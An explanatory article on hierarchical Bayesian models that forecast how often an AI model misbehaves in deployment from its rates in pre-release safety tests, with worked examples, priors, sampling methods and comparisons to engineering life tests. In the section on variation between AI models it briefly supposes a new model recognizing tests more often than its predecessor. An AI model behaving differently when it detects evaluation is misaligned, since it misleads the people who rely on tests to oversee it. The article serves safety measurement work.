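# Hierarchical models linking AI misbehavior rates in evaluations and in deployment

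## Two misbehavior rates and the ratio between them

Companies that build AI language models measure how often a model breaks their rules in tests before release and, less often, in samples of real conversations afterwards. The two rates can differ greatly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting study from OpenAI, reports both rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in March 2026. The model produced hateful content in 5.7% of trials on a test set called Challenging Prompts and in 0.039% of replies in real ChatGPT traffic. The ratio of the deployment rate to the test rate is about 0.0068, which means the test rate was about 146 times the deployment rate. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats this ratio as unknown and estimates it from every AI model and every kind of misbehavior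 for which both rates exist. It then uses the ratio and a new AI model's test results to forecast that model's misbehavior rate in deployment, with a margin of error.

The test result has the advantage of coming first, on March 5, 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. But OpenAI built the test from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and the card warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Challenging prompts make a rare behavior frequent enough to compare one model with the next. At a rate of 39 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary replies would contain 0.4 hateful ones on average, and two samples in three would contain none, whereas 1,000 challenging prompts produce 57 hateful replies. The test doesn't show how often real users send such prompts.

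A risk estimate needs the rate in real use, because the number of people who receive a hateful reply depends on that rate and on the volume of traffic. But developers can measure this rate only after they have decided to release the model. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The rate is also estimated from few flagged replies. If each of the roughly 700,000 conversations in their GPT-5.4 sample supplied one graded reply, the hate rate corresponds to about 270 flagged replies, and the rate for extremist content, 4.6 per 100,000, to about 32. A developer with a hundredth of that traffic would have almost no flagged replies to count. OpenAI's sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models.

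### What the two rates count

Misbehavior here means a model output or action that breaks a stated rule, as judged by a fixed grading procedure. The lab rate is the share of evaluation trials in which a given misbehavior occurs. A trial is one run of the model on one prompt or task that the developer or an outside evaluator controls. The field rate is the share of real uses in which the same misbehavior occurs after deployment. The transfer factor is the field rate divided by the lab rate, for the same model and category of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4 in the hate category, it is the 0.0068 given above.

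The denominator of both rates is exposure, the number of opportunities for misbehavior, counted in a stated unit such as turns (single replies), sessions (whole conversations) or tasks. Collections of incidents usually don't include exposure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how common a failure is, because it samples public disclosures and not deployed systems. A vendor that diligently discloses its failures looks worse in such a catalogue than one that doesn't. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the lack of a denominator also undermines the incident-reporting rules of the European Union and several US states.

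The numerator depends on the grader, the person or model that labels each output as misbehavior or not. In the ChatGPT study, the grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. Grading errors that affect only one of the two rates distort the ratio between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a lab rate for hate of 13.2%, more than double that of GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules permit. Using that lab rate without correction would have shrunk the transfer factor even if nothing had changed in real use.

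False alarms distort field rates more than lab rates. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 harmless replies. That adds only about 0.02 percentage points to a lab rate of 5.7%, but in the field it produces about 20 false flags per 100,000 turns, half of the 39 that OpenAI counted. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. An average of 95.5% of its flags were right in the two pools where the target was common, but only 18.3% were right in the third, where the target made up 10.5% of the items. Hateful replies in ChatGPT are several hundred times rarer than the target in that third pool, so a grader that does very well on test data can still measure a field rate poorly.

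### Turns, sessions and the size of the ratio

The rate of 39 per 100,000 is per turn. Finding how many conversations go wrong requires a rate per session, and the transfer factor depends on which unit is used. Suppose every session has five model replies. If hateful replies occur independently, about 195 of 100,000 sessions contain at least one, and the factor rises from 0.0068 to 0.034. If they cluster completely, so that a session with one hateful reply has five, the session rate is still 39 per 100,000 and the factor does not change. The actual session rate is presumably between these two, since a user who has steered a model into hateful output may well continue. Because the choice of unit can change the transfer factor by up to five times for the same model, conversations and grader, the factor is hard to interpret without its unit.

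This calculation kept the lab rate fixed, but the lab rate also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI grades only the final reply in its standard tests, but in its simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it counts a violation in any of the model's replies. Dividing a field rate per turn by a lab rate per conversation would give a ratio that reflects the different units as well as any difference in behavior.

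The choice of unit can also alter a comparison between models. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply, which gives each reply more chances to contain an error.

For chat, the turn is the practical unit to count, because OpenAI's published lab and field rates are both based on grading single replies. For agents, it is usually safer to count whole tasks. An agent may call tools hundreds of times within one task, and an early mistake can cause later ones, so a hundred bad steps may amount to one failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts its statistical model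 to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because shared memory or tools make outcomes depend on one another.

### Three ways to use a test result

The binomial model, the simplest model of such counts, assumes independence. It treats each exposure as a toss of the same heavily biased coin and the misbehavior count as the number of heads. If the true rate is 39 hateful replies per 100,000 turns, most samples of 100,000 turns would still contain anywhere from 27 to 51 by chance alone. A sample of 5,000 turns would contain two on average, but one such sample in seven would contain none, so finding none is poor evidence that the rate is zero.

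Bayesian statistics handles sparse data by starting from a prior, a distribution over the rates that seem plausible before the count. The count then updates the prior into a posterior, the distribution over rates that remain plausible. Williams and colleagues use a very weak prior, equivalent to having seen half a misbehavior and half a clean reply. With it, zero misbehaviors in 5,000 replies gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000. A prior can carry far more information than this, and the available methods differ on how much of it should come from the lab.

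An analyst can ignore the lab data and estimate the field rate from the field count alone. Statisticians call this no pooling, because it treats each source of data separately. Before release there is no field count, so the analyst has only a guess or the previous model's field rate.

The opposite choice is to assume that misbehavior rates are the same in evaluations and in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) comes close to this. It runs 90 prompts repeatedly, for 9,000 generations per model, and multiplies the observed failure rate by the expected number of user queries to get an expected number of failures. The paper checks how this number changes under three definitions of failure, but keeps the transfer factor at one throughout. For GPT-5.4, a factor of one would predict 5,700 hateful replies per 100,000, whereas OpenAI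 counted 39. A milder version of the same idea is to apply a fixed discount, as OpenAI does in its test for gender bias. The test's prompts are designed to be about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so the company divides the score by ten. This sets the transfer factor at exactly 0.1, with no margin of error. The factor for GPT-5.4's hateful replies is about fifteen times smaller.

*A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes hierarchical models in general as a compromise between analyzing each group separately and lumping all the data together. This compromise is called partial pooling. Here a group is one AI model and one category of misbehavior, and the transfer factors are what is pooled. Each group has its own transfer factor, but the hierarchical model pulls the estimate towards the average of the others, strongly where the group has little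 data and hardly at all where it has plenty.

In a hypothetical example, a new model misbehaves in 57 of 1,000 lab trials. Multiplying this rate by a transfer factor of about 0.007, estimated from earlier models and categories, gives a forecast of about 40 misbehaviors per 100,000 turns in the field. The analyst gives this forecast the same weight as 2 misbehaviors observed in 5,000 real turns. The table compares the methods' estimates of the field rate per 100,000 turns, before release and then for two possible field counts.

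| Method | Before release | After 0 in 5,000 turns | After 60 in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the lab | none | 0 | 60 |
| Treat lab and field as the same | 5,700 | 950 | 116 |
| Partial pooling | 40 | 20 | 59 |

With 100,000 real turns, partial pooling gives nearly the same answer as ignoring the lab data, so the analyst could have skipped them. The estimate that lumps lab and field data together is still almost twice as high as it should be, because it counts 57 failures on hard prompts as if they had occurred in ordinary use. Partial pooling is worth the extra work in the first two columns, where field data are absent or scarce.

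The method can also go most wrong in those columns. The forecast of 40 depends entirely on the 0.007 and on the assumption that nothing known in advance marks the new model's factor as likely to differ from the earlier ones (exchangeability). The weight given to past factors matters as much. Using 2 in 5,000 may give them too little weight if they agreed closely, and gives them far too much if they varied a hundredfold. A full hierarchical model estimates this weight from the scatter among past factors, whereas in the example it was simply chosen.

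### Published work and what is missing from it

Several parts of the approach have been published, and the hierarchical models of evaluation results are the best developed. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies partial pooling and binomial counts to evaluation results, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. NIST, the US standards institute, presents a related method in *New Report* (February 2026) and tries it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. But that wider population still consists of test questions, and nobody has shown that users ask the same kind.

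Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues bring the estimate closer to actual use by weighting the results for each type of task by how often users are expected to bring it, so a model used mostly for Python is judged mostly on Python. But the failure rate within each task type still comes from benchmark data. If real Python requests are messier than the benchmark's, reweighting the task types won't correct the estimate.

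Other work extrapolates from a small number of queries to a large one. Anthropic's research on forecasting rare behaviors found that the risk from the worst queries follows a regular curve as the number of queries grows, and used the curve to predict behavior at deployment scale from much smaller tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk on unseen queries from a sample of tested ones. Both address the problem that users send far more queries than any test contains. The transfer factor addresses a separate problem, which is that users' queries also differ from those in the tests.

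The most similar statistical model deals with AI products rather than misbehavior. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks whether a change that improves an AI product's score in offline tests also improves what its users do. His model, written at Spotify, treats the two effects of each change as a pair drawn from a common distribution and removes the measurement noise from both. He tried it on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, with a language model rating how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even though the measurements on both sides were fairly precise. This is not very surprising, since a clear headline may not attract clicks, but it shows that an offline score and a user outcome can both be measured well and still be only weakly related.

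For AI misbehavior itself, the closest published attempt is a regression in the ChatGPT study. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of nine categories, predicting the field rate from the lab rate, both on logarithmic scales. Each line had only three data points, one for each of three earlier models. Data from one category, such as hate, do not affect the line for another, such as harassment, and each forecast is a single number without a distribution around it. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 proposal from the AI governance research organization GovAI, had called for tests of this general sort, in which developers predict how evaluation results will carry over to a wider range of situations.

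As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit lab and field counts of AI misbehavior in one hierarchical model, with an uncertain transfer factor estimated jointly across models and categories. Even the ratio of 0.0068 for hate had to be calculated from two rates that OpenAI published side by side.

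## The hierarchical model step by step

The hierarchical model starts from the number of failures in lab trials and the number of misbehaviors in field turns for each pair of AI model and misbehavior category. Four layers connect these two counts. In the table, ∼ means "follows the distribution" and log is the natural logarithm.

| Layer | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lab count | x ∼ Binomial(n, p) | x failures in n trials, given an unknown lab rate p |
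| Field count | y ∼ Poisson(N × q) | y misbehaviors in N turns, given an unknown field rate q |
| Link | log q = log p + δ | The field rate is the lab rate times the transfer factor, whose logarithm is δ |
| Distribution of factors | δ ∼ Normal(μ, τ) | Log factors scatter around μ with standard deviation τ |

The worked example that follows uses hypothetical numbers.

The lab count needs a binomial distribution because lab failures can be common. In the field, where there are many turns and misbehavior is rare, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same answers as the binomial and is easier to work with. At a true rate of 3 per 100,000, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100,000 turns is 4.98% under either distribution. The Poisson also works when exposure isn't a whole number of trials, such as hours of operation.

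On the log scale, multiplying by the transfer factor becomes adding δ, and an estimate ten times too high is as far from the truth as one ten times too low. The median transfer factor has logarithm μ, and τ measures how widely the factors spread around it. If τ is 1, about two-thirds of transfer factors lie within 2.7 times the median in either direction, and 95% lie within 7.1 times. A few large factors raise the mean above the median, to 1.65 times the median when τ is 1. Planning for the expected number of incidents requires the mean.

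The last layer comes from random-effects meta-analysis, which medical statisticians use to combine trials whose true effects differ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that it is enough to judge the trials' effects exchangeable before seeing the data, so the trials need not be a random sample from a larger population. That helps here because nobody picks AI models at random. The bell shape is a separate assumption. Higgins and colleagues describe it as the simplest choice, with only two parameters, and don't expect any such distribution to be exactly true.

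### Combining the forecast with the field count

Suppose a new AI model fails 60 of 1,000 lab trials. Earlier pairs gave a typical transfer factor of 1/1,000 (so μ is about −6.9) and a τ of 1. Multiplying the lab rate of 6% by 1/1,000 gives a forecast of 6 misbehaviors per 100,000 turns.

The variance of this forecast on the log scale, V, is the sum of two parts. Uncertainty in the lab rate contributes (1 − p)/x, or 0.94/60, which is about 0.016. The scatter of the factors contributes τ², which is 1. V is therefore about 1.016, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 43 per 100,000. Ten times as many lab trials would lower V only to 1.002, so more testing of the same kind would hardly narrow the forecast.

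After release, the developer finds 3 misbehaviors in 100,000 turns. The logarithm of a Poisson count has a sampling variance of roughly one over the count, here s² = 1/3. The problem is now to combine two uncertain values for log q: the forecast f, with variance V, and the field estimate g = log(y/N), with variance s². If both have normal errors, the posterior for log q is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

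exp[−(log q − f)² / 2V] × exp[−(log q − g)² / 2s²]

This product is itself a bell curve. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (log q − f)/V + (log q − g)/s² = 0, and solving for log q gives its center:

log q = w × g + (1 − w) × f, where w = V / (V + s²)

The combined estimate has variance 1 / (1/V + 1/s²). The weight on the forecast, 1 − w, measures shrinkage, which is how far the estimate is pulled from the pair's own field data towards the value predicted from other pairs. Higgins and colleagues give the same formula for medical trials.

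In the example, w is 0.75, so the estimate is 3^0.75 × 6^0.25, or 3.6 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.5.

The weighting is three to one because a field count of y has a precision (one over its variance) of about y on the log scale, while the forecast has a precision of 1/V, or about 1. The forecast therefore counts for about as much as one observed misbehavior. In the previous section's table, the forecast had the weight of 2 misbehaviors, which corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.7.

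The normal approximation is questionable with only 3 events, but an exact calculation is easy for a single pair. It multiplies the Poisson probability of seeing 3 misbehaviors by the forecast's probability at each field rate on a fine grid. The approximate and exact results, per 100,000 turns, are close at the center but differ at the upper end.

| Basis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lab forecast alone | 6.0 | 0.8 to 43 |
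| Field count alone, normal approximation | 3.0 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| Both, normal approximation | 3.6 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Both, exact Poisson | 3.3 (median), 3.6 (mean) | 1.2 to 7.7 |

The approximation exaggerates the upper limit because it makes high rates too compatible with a low count. If the true rate were 9.5, a count of 3 would be about 5% as likely as it would be at a rate of 3, but the approximation gives 14%. The approximation fails when there are no misbehaviors, since one over zero is infinite. The exact calculation still works, and for 0 in 100,000 turns it gives a median of about 1.3 per 100,000. An analyst with only a few events should use the exact form and keep the weighting formula for understanding what affects the answer.

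### Variation between categories and between AI models

In the example a single number, τ, describes all the scatter among transfer factors. With several AI models and several categories, an analyst can split it:

δ = μ + category effect + AI-model effect + remainder

Each of the last three terms has its own normal distribution centered on zero, and their variances add up to τ².

The category variance measures lasting differences between kinds of misbehavior. For example, a test of hateful content may use prompts far more extreme than ordinary traffic, while a test about self-harm may use prompts close to what users write. This difference recurs for every AI model given the same tests, so results from earlier models can reveal it.

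The AI-model variance measures shifts that affect all categories of one release together. For example, a new AI model may recognize tests more often than its predecessor, or the developer may change the instructions that the product adds to each conversation. Nobody can observe this shift before release, but once field counts for a few categories arrive, they also improve the estimates for the others.

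The remainder applies to only one pair. For instance, it would cover safety training that happened to fix one model's failures on the self-harm test without changing its replies to real users.

These effects are crossed, meaning that every category appears under every AI model. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models perform across languages, has a similar structure. It fits separate standard deviations for languages, for combinations of language and AI model, and for combinations of language and benchmark, to find out how much of the variation belongs to the language itself. An analyst of transfer factors would want to know the same about categories, because only the variation that persists across AI models helps to forecast the next release.

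Suppose the spreads are 0.8 for categories, 0.4 for AI models and 0.45 for the remainder. Together they give a τ of 1, as in the example. If earlier data have established the category effect precisely, the uncertainty in a forecast for a new AI model comes only from the other two, which have a combined spread of 0.6. The factor then has a 95% chance of being within 3.2 times the forecast, instead of 7.1. Most of this improvement is lost when the category is new.

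The split also matters when a developer adds up the categories to forecast total misbehavior. Errors from the remainder partly cancel in the sum, but an AI-model effect moves every category in the same direction. Treating the categories as independent would make the total look more certain than it is.

### What the counts can identify

The example took μ and τ as known, but one lab-field pair is not enough to estimate either. The pair's observed ratio is 3 per 100,000 divided by 6%, or 1/2,000. This is equally consistent with a typical factor of 1/2,000 and no deviation, a typical factor of 1/1,000 and a pair at half that value, or a typical factor of 1/100 and a pair at one-twentieth of that value. More field data on this pair would make the estimate of its ratio more precise, but separating μ from the pair's own deviation requires data from other pairs.

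The average across several pairs gives an estimate of μ. Subtracting the expected sampling noise from the scatter between pairs gives an estimate of τ, but this estimate is very uncertain with only a handful of pairs. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows the problem with data on test coaching in eight schools. A flat prior on the spread between schools gave reasonable results with all eight schools, but when Gelman kept only three, the same prior allowed implausibly large spreads. With one or two groups, a flat prior leads to an infinite spread and no pooling. The data can also never rule out a spread of zero, because sampling noise could always account for some scatter.

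Higgins and colleagues give an approximate formula for the interval around a new unit's effect that allows for this uncertainty. It replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution, which depends on the number of units. Suppose the estimated τ is 1 and the counts behind each past factor are large. With nine past pairs, the 95% interval for a new factor extends about 12-fold in each direction, compared with 7.1-fold when μ and τ are known. With three past pairs, it extends more than two million-fold, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. A Bayesian analysis can give a narrower interval, but only because its prior excludes such extreme values.

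The number of pairs can also overstate how much the data show about variation between AI models. Nine categories measured on one AI model give nine pairs but only one AI-model effect. That effect shifts all nine factors equally, so the data cannot distinguish it from μ and provide no information about how much AI models vary. Three AI models with nine categories each give 27 pairs but only three observations of the AI-model effect. The regressions in the ChatGPT study had only three such observations, and combining the nine categories in one statistical model would not have added a fourth.

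A lab count of zero causes a different problem. Williams and colleagues report no extremist replies on the Challenging Prompts test for any of the three earlier models. Under their half-a-failure prior, 0 failures in 100 trials becomes a lab rate of about 0.5%, while 0 in 1,000 becomes 0.05%, so the apparent transfer factor would differ tenfold because of the size of the test. A binomial lab layer represents the uncertainty better because it leaves a wide range of possible lab rates, but the forecast then depends on the prior for p. For such a category, it makes more sense to pool the field rates of earlier AI models directly and use the lab result only as an upper limit.

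Finally, grading errors affect the transfer factor estimated from the counts. If a grader misses half of all misbehavior in the field and none in the lab, the estimate of μ is too low by log 2, and no one can detect the error from the counts alone. Higgins and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine, where real differences between trials and flaws in their design both add to the observed scatter and are hard to tell apart.

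### Variants and when to use them

The basic link assumes strict proportionality: if the lab rate doubles, so does the field rate. A more flexible link adds a slope, β:

log q = log p₀ + μ + β × (log p − log p₀) + deviation

Here p₀ is a typical lab rate, so μ still describes the usual factor at that rate. A slope of 1 makes the field rate proportional to the lab rate again, and a slope of 0 means the lab result does not help forecast the field rate. With a slope of 0.5, a tenfold fall in the lab rate predicts only about a threefold fall in the field rate.

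The regressions by Williams and colleagues have a free slope of this kind. With only three data points per line, one unusual release can tilt a line steeply or reverse its direction. The fit also treats the measured lab rates as exact, although noise in a predictor generally flattens a regression line. The hierarchical model reduces this bias because it estimates the true lab rates along with its other parameters. A free slope is useful when lab rates vary widely across AI models, or when a new model's lab rate falls outside the earlier range. With few AI models, the hierarchical model should pool information about the slope across categories, using a prior centered on 1.

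A second change is to replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which handles unusual pairs better. Under a normal distribution with a τ of 1, a factor more than 20 times above or below the typical one should occur about 3 times in 1,000. Such a pair inflates the estimate of τ and makes the forecasts for every other pair less precise. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, a methodological review, describes the t-distribution as the simplest way to allow for some extreme effects. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance would produce a deviation that large about 13 times in 1,000. It therefore pulls an extreme but well-measured pair less strongly towards the rest and reduces that pair's influence on the others.

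A t-distribution suits data in which most factors agree and one or two are far off for a special reason, such as the translation requests that raised GPT-5.5's lab rate for hate. The choice of distribution often matters little, though. When Higgins and colleagues tried the t-distribution on 14 psychological studies, the interval for a new study widened only from (−0.12, 0.84) to (−0.16, 0.89). *Meta-analysis Using Flexible Random-effects Distribution Models* (Noma, Nagashima and colleagues, 2022) presents two real datasets for which the normal distribution is clearly unsuitable and proposes five flexible alternatives. A dozen transfer factors would hardly be enough to choose among them.

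When an analyst knows why factors should differ, a covariate for that reason, such as the source of the prompts, is better than a heavy-tailed distribution. A test built from prompts that caused failures before should have a factor far below one, while a random sample of past traffic should have a factor near one. Pooling the two without a covariate would produce a large τ that mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of test. With the covariate, the analyst only has to assume that tests of the same kind are exchangeable.

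Tool use is another candidate covariate. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) test the AI model and its scaffold as a unit, because the scaffold, the software that lets a language model act as an agent, contributes substantially to performance on agent benchmarks. If the lab and the product use different scaffolds, the transfer factor includes the effect of that difference. But a covariate that varies only between AI models has just one data point per model, so with three models it could seem to explain almost any differences among them.

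The counts may also need a distribution with more variance, because failures cluster. If the 1,000 lab trials were 100 prompts run ten times each, the 60 failures could come from six prompts that always fail. The lab data would then provide about as much information as 6 independent failures instead of 60. In the example, this lowers the estimate only from 3.6 to 3.5, because most of the forecast's uncertainty already comes from τ. Clustering in the field has a larger effect. If all 3 misbehaviors came from one conversation, they would count as roughly one independent event. The estimate would rise to 4.2, and the interval would widen to about 1.1 to 17. A beta-binomial distribution allows for clusters in the lab counts, and a negative binomial distribution allows for them in the field counts.

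A final variant replaces log rates with log odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. The two are nearly identical when misbehavior is rare, but when failures are common, as they can be in agent tests, log odds prevent the model from forecasting a rate above 100%.

### Fitting the model by simulation

When μ and τ are unknown, the posterior has no simple formula, so software draws thousands of samples from it. Each sample contains one plausible value for every lab rate, every transfer factor, μ and τ. To forecast a new AI model's deployment rate, the analyst draws a new transfer factor for each sample from the normal distribution with that sample's μ and τ. The analyst then multiplies this factor by the sample's lab rate for the new model. The spread of the results includes the uncertainty about μ and τ that the worked example left out.

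The usual method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current parameter values as the position of a particle and simulates its motion, in small steps, towards regions of high probability. Small values of τ make sampling difficult. When τ is 0.05, nearly all the log factors must lie within 0.1 of μ, but when τ is 2, they can range over several units. The plausible region is therefore shaped like a funnel, with a wide mouth where τ is large and a very narrow neck where it is small. In *Sampling the Funnel*, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) explain that no single step size works well in both parts. A sampler with large steps may never enter the neck, even though plots of its progress can show no sign of a problem. It would then miss the small values of τ, overstate the scatter between pairs and pool too little.

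Few pairs and sparse counts make this more likely, because they cannot rule out a small τ. The standard remedy is to rewrite each log factor as δ = μ + τ × z, where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is mathematically the same, but the sampler now explores z, whose prior range doesn't depend on τ. Betancourt and Girolami compared the two forms in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013) and found the rewritten one more efficient when the data were sparse.

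When a pair has plenty of data, the original form often works better, because the field count alone determines δ. GPT-5.4's hate category, with about 270 flagged replies, would be such a pair. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida note that real datasets often mix groups with plenty of data and groups with little, and describe methods that choose the form separately for each group.

When there are few pairs, the analyst needs to choose the prior on τ deliberately. Gelman recommends a flat prior in general, but for fewer than about five groups he recommends a more restrictive one, such as a half-Cauchy, which favors moderate values and allows large ones. He advises against the inverse-gamma prior, once a common default, because its supposedly neutral settings can strongly influence the result when the spread is small. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance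 parameters* (2018), favors a half-normal prior with scale 1. For log transfer factors, that prior gives τ a 95% chance of being below 2. Even a τ of 2 would let factors vary about 50-fold in each direction, so the prior excludes few values that an analyst would find believable.

### Checking the fit

To check the sampler, the analyst runs several independent chains and compares them with a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1. The software also reports divergences, points where the simulated motion broke down, which often indicate a funnel the sampler has not explored. In a more demanding test, the analyst invents values for μ and τ, generates artificial lab and field counts from them, and fits the model to those counts. Over many repetitions, the 95% intervals should contain the invented values about 95% of the time.

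Before looking at any field data, the analyst can also simulate from the priors. If the lab rate is again 6% and the prior for μ is centered on 1/1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, there is a one-in-six chance that the simulated field rate exceeds 100%. A standard deviation of 2 would still cover typical factors from about 1/50,000 to 1/20, and would almost never produce an impossible rate.

Field counts simulated from the fitted model should resemble the real ones. An analyst might compare the two on the number of categories with no misbehavior, or on the largest gap between two AI models in the same category. If the real counts have more extreme values than almost all the simulations, a clustered count distribution or a heavier tail may be necessary.

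A separate check is needed to show whether the hierarchical model can forecast a new release. The analyst must leave out all the field counts for one AI model, fit the hierarchical model to the remaining data, and compare its forecasts with the omitted counts. Leaving out single pairs is too lenient, because the hierarchical model could then estimate the AI model's shared shift from its remaining categories.

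The score should reward forecasts that represent their uncertainty accurately. Williams and colleagues score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed count. Under a single forecast of 6 per 100,000, a count of 30 in 100,000 turns has a probability of about 2 in a trillion. Under the example's full distribution, with a τ of 1, the probability is about 4 in 1,000. Both forecasts have the same center, but the single number would score far worse because it leaves out uncertainty about the rate.

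### HiBayES, a tool without a field layer

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, already handles much of this for evaluation data. Its statistical models use log odds and the rewritten form of the group effects. One of these nests subdomains within domains and domains within AI models, with a separate spread at each level. The software runs four chains using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets the path length automatically. The recommended workflow includes simulating from the priors, checking R-hat and looking for divergences, and formally comparing competing models.

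In one of its two examples relevant to transfer factors, Luettgau and colleagues analyzed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because most of the items were reasoning items, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. μ is the same kind of average, so a category with millions of field turns doesn't dominate it merely through volume.

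The other example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary around its predicted value, fit these results better than a binomial model. Agent misbehavior may well cluster in the same way, since an agent that misbehaves on a task once will probably do so again on the same task.

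The priors in these examples would not suit transfer factors. Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between domains a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which makes values above 0.2 unlikely. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 on the log-odds scale, and it took thousands of items to overcome that prior. With a few field events per category, the same prior would force the factors to be almost equal.

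HiBayES has no deployment count and no transfer factor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that it implicitly assumes the test data represent actual use. The institute's summary of HiBayES lists predicting real-world results from automated benchmarks as a possible future extension. A field layer would need only a short piece of code with a Poisson count, the link equation and a distribution for the factors. Matched lab and field counts from enough AI models would be much harder to obtain. Without them, HiBayES could correctly report for the worked example that the lab rate probably lies between 4.7% and 7.7%, but the field rate could still be anywhere from 0.8 to 43 per 100,000.

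## How other fields carry test results over to real use

Manufacturers, military testers and toxicologists also have to predict performance in real use from tests under artificial conditions, and some of them have the matched counts that AI developers mostly lack. Their statistical models have the same basic form as the one above, a test result multiplied by an uncertain factor. The factor can vary between customers in some models and between products in others, and in one widely studied case it is the same for every product.

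### Life tests and warranty returns

A washing machine should last for years, so a test at normal use would end long after the product launch. Engineers shorten the wait with an accelerated life test, which exposes the product to more heat, a higher voltage or heavier use. The acceleration factor is the lifetime in normal use divided by the lifetime in the test. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months, an acceleration factor of 14. Engineers can calculate this factor without field data if they can assume that the bearing wears out after the same number of loads, however quickly the loads are run.

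OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test speeds up failure in a similar way, but no physical law connects failures on hard prompts to failures on ordinary ones. Escobar and Meeker accept extrapolation when physics or long experience with similar tests supports it. They warn that without such support, a curve can fit the test data very well and still give nonsensical predictions for normal conditions.

Engineers also distinguish life tests, which measure how long a product lasts, from tests that look for weak points, which some call elephant tests. After an elephant test, they change the design to remove the weakness, so using the results to predict field failures is very risky. In one case, a company made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred in use. Red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find failures that its developer can then fix, is much closer to an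 elephant test than to a life test.

When nobody knows the conditions of use well enough to calculate the factor, engineers can estimate it from an earlier product. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009), in *Using accelerated life tests results to predict product field reliability*, relate life tests to field data such as warranty returns and predict the failures of a newly designed product with two failure modes. Their model assumes that each unit has a constant rate of use and that these rates follow a lognormal distribution across customers. The lab test shows how much use a part survives, and the warranty data show how quickly customers accumulate that use. For the new product, engineers run new lab tests but keep the old distribution of use rates, so the prediction requires the new product to operate in the same environment as the old one.

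The data came from a product called Appliance B, whose turbine could fail by cracking or by wear. If the two failures are independent at a given rate of use, the chance of surviving both at that rate is the product of the chances of surviving each. But heavy use makes both failures happen sooner, so across all customers they tend to occur in the same machines.

Rate of use is only one of the ways in which customers differ. Ye, Hong and Xie (2013), in *How Do Heterogeneities in Operating Environments Affect Field Failure Predictions*, replace it with a random factor Z that covers every unobserved difference, including climate and handling:

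field hazard at time t = Z × lab hazard at time t

The hazard is the failure rate among units that are still working. Each unit has one value of Z for life, and Z follows a gamma distribution across units. Ye and colleagues chose this distribution partly because it gives a simple formula for field lifetimes, which they could check against the warranty data. The lab lifetime and the size of Z can both be identified from the lab and field data together, but not from the field data alone.

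Ye and colleagues applied the method to wear failures in Appliance B. Eight of 10 units failed in the lab, and there were 93 wear failures among 4,708 units in the field. The method requires the failure rate to rise with age in the same way in both settings. Separate estimates of the shape parameter, which describes this rise, were 1.55 in the lab and 2.66 in the field. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but with only eight lab failures, the significance test could easily have missed a real difference.

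In the combined fit, Z has a mean of about 0.075, so the average field unit starts with about one-thirteenth of the lab hazard. But units vary widely: the fitted distribution implies that about 2% face harsher conditions than the lab, while more than half have a hazard so low that they would practically never wear out. Chat traffic could have a similar pattern if a small share of users cause most of the misbehavior.

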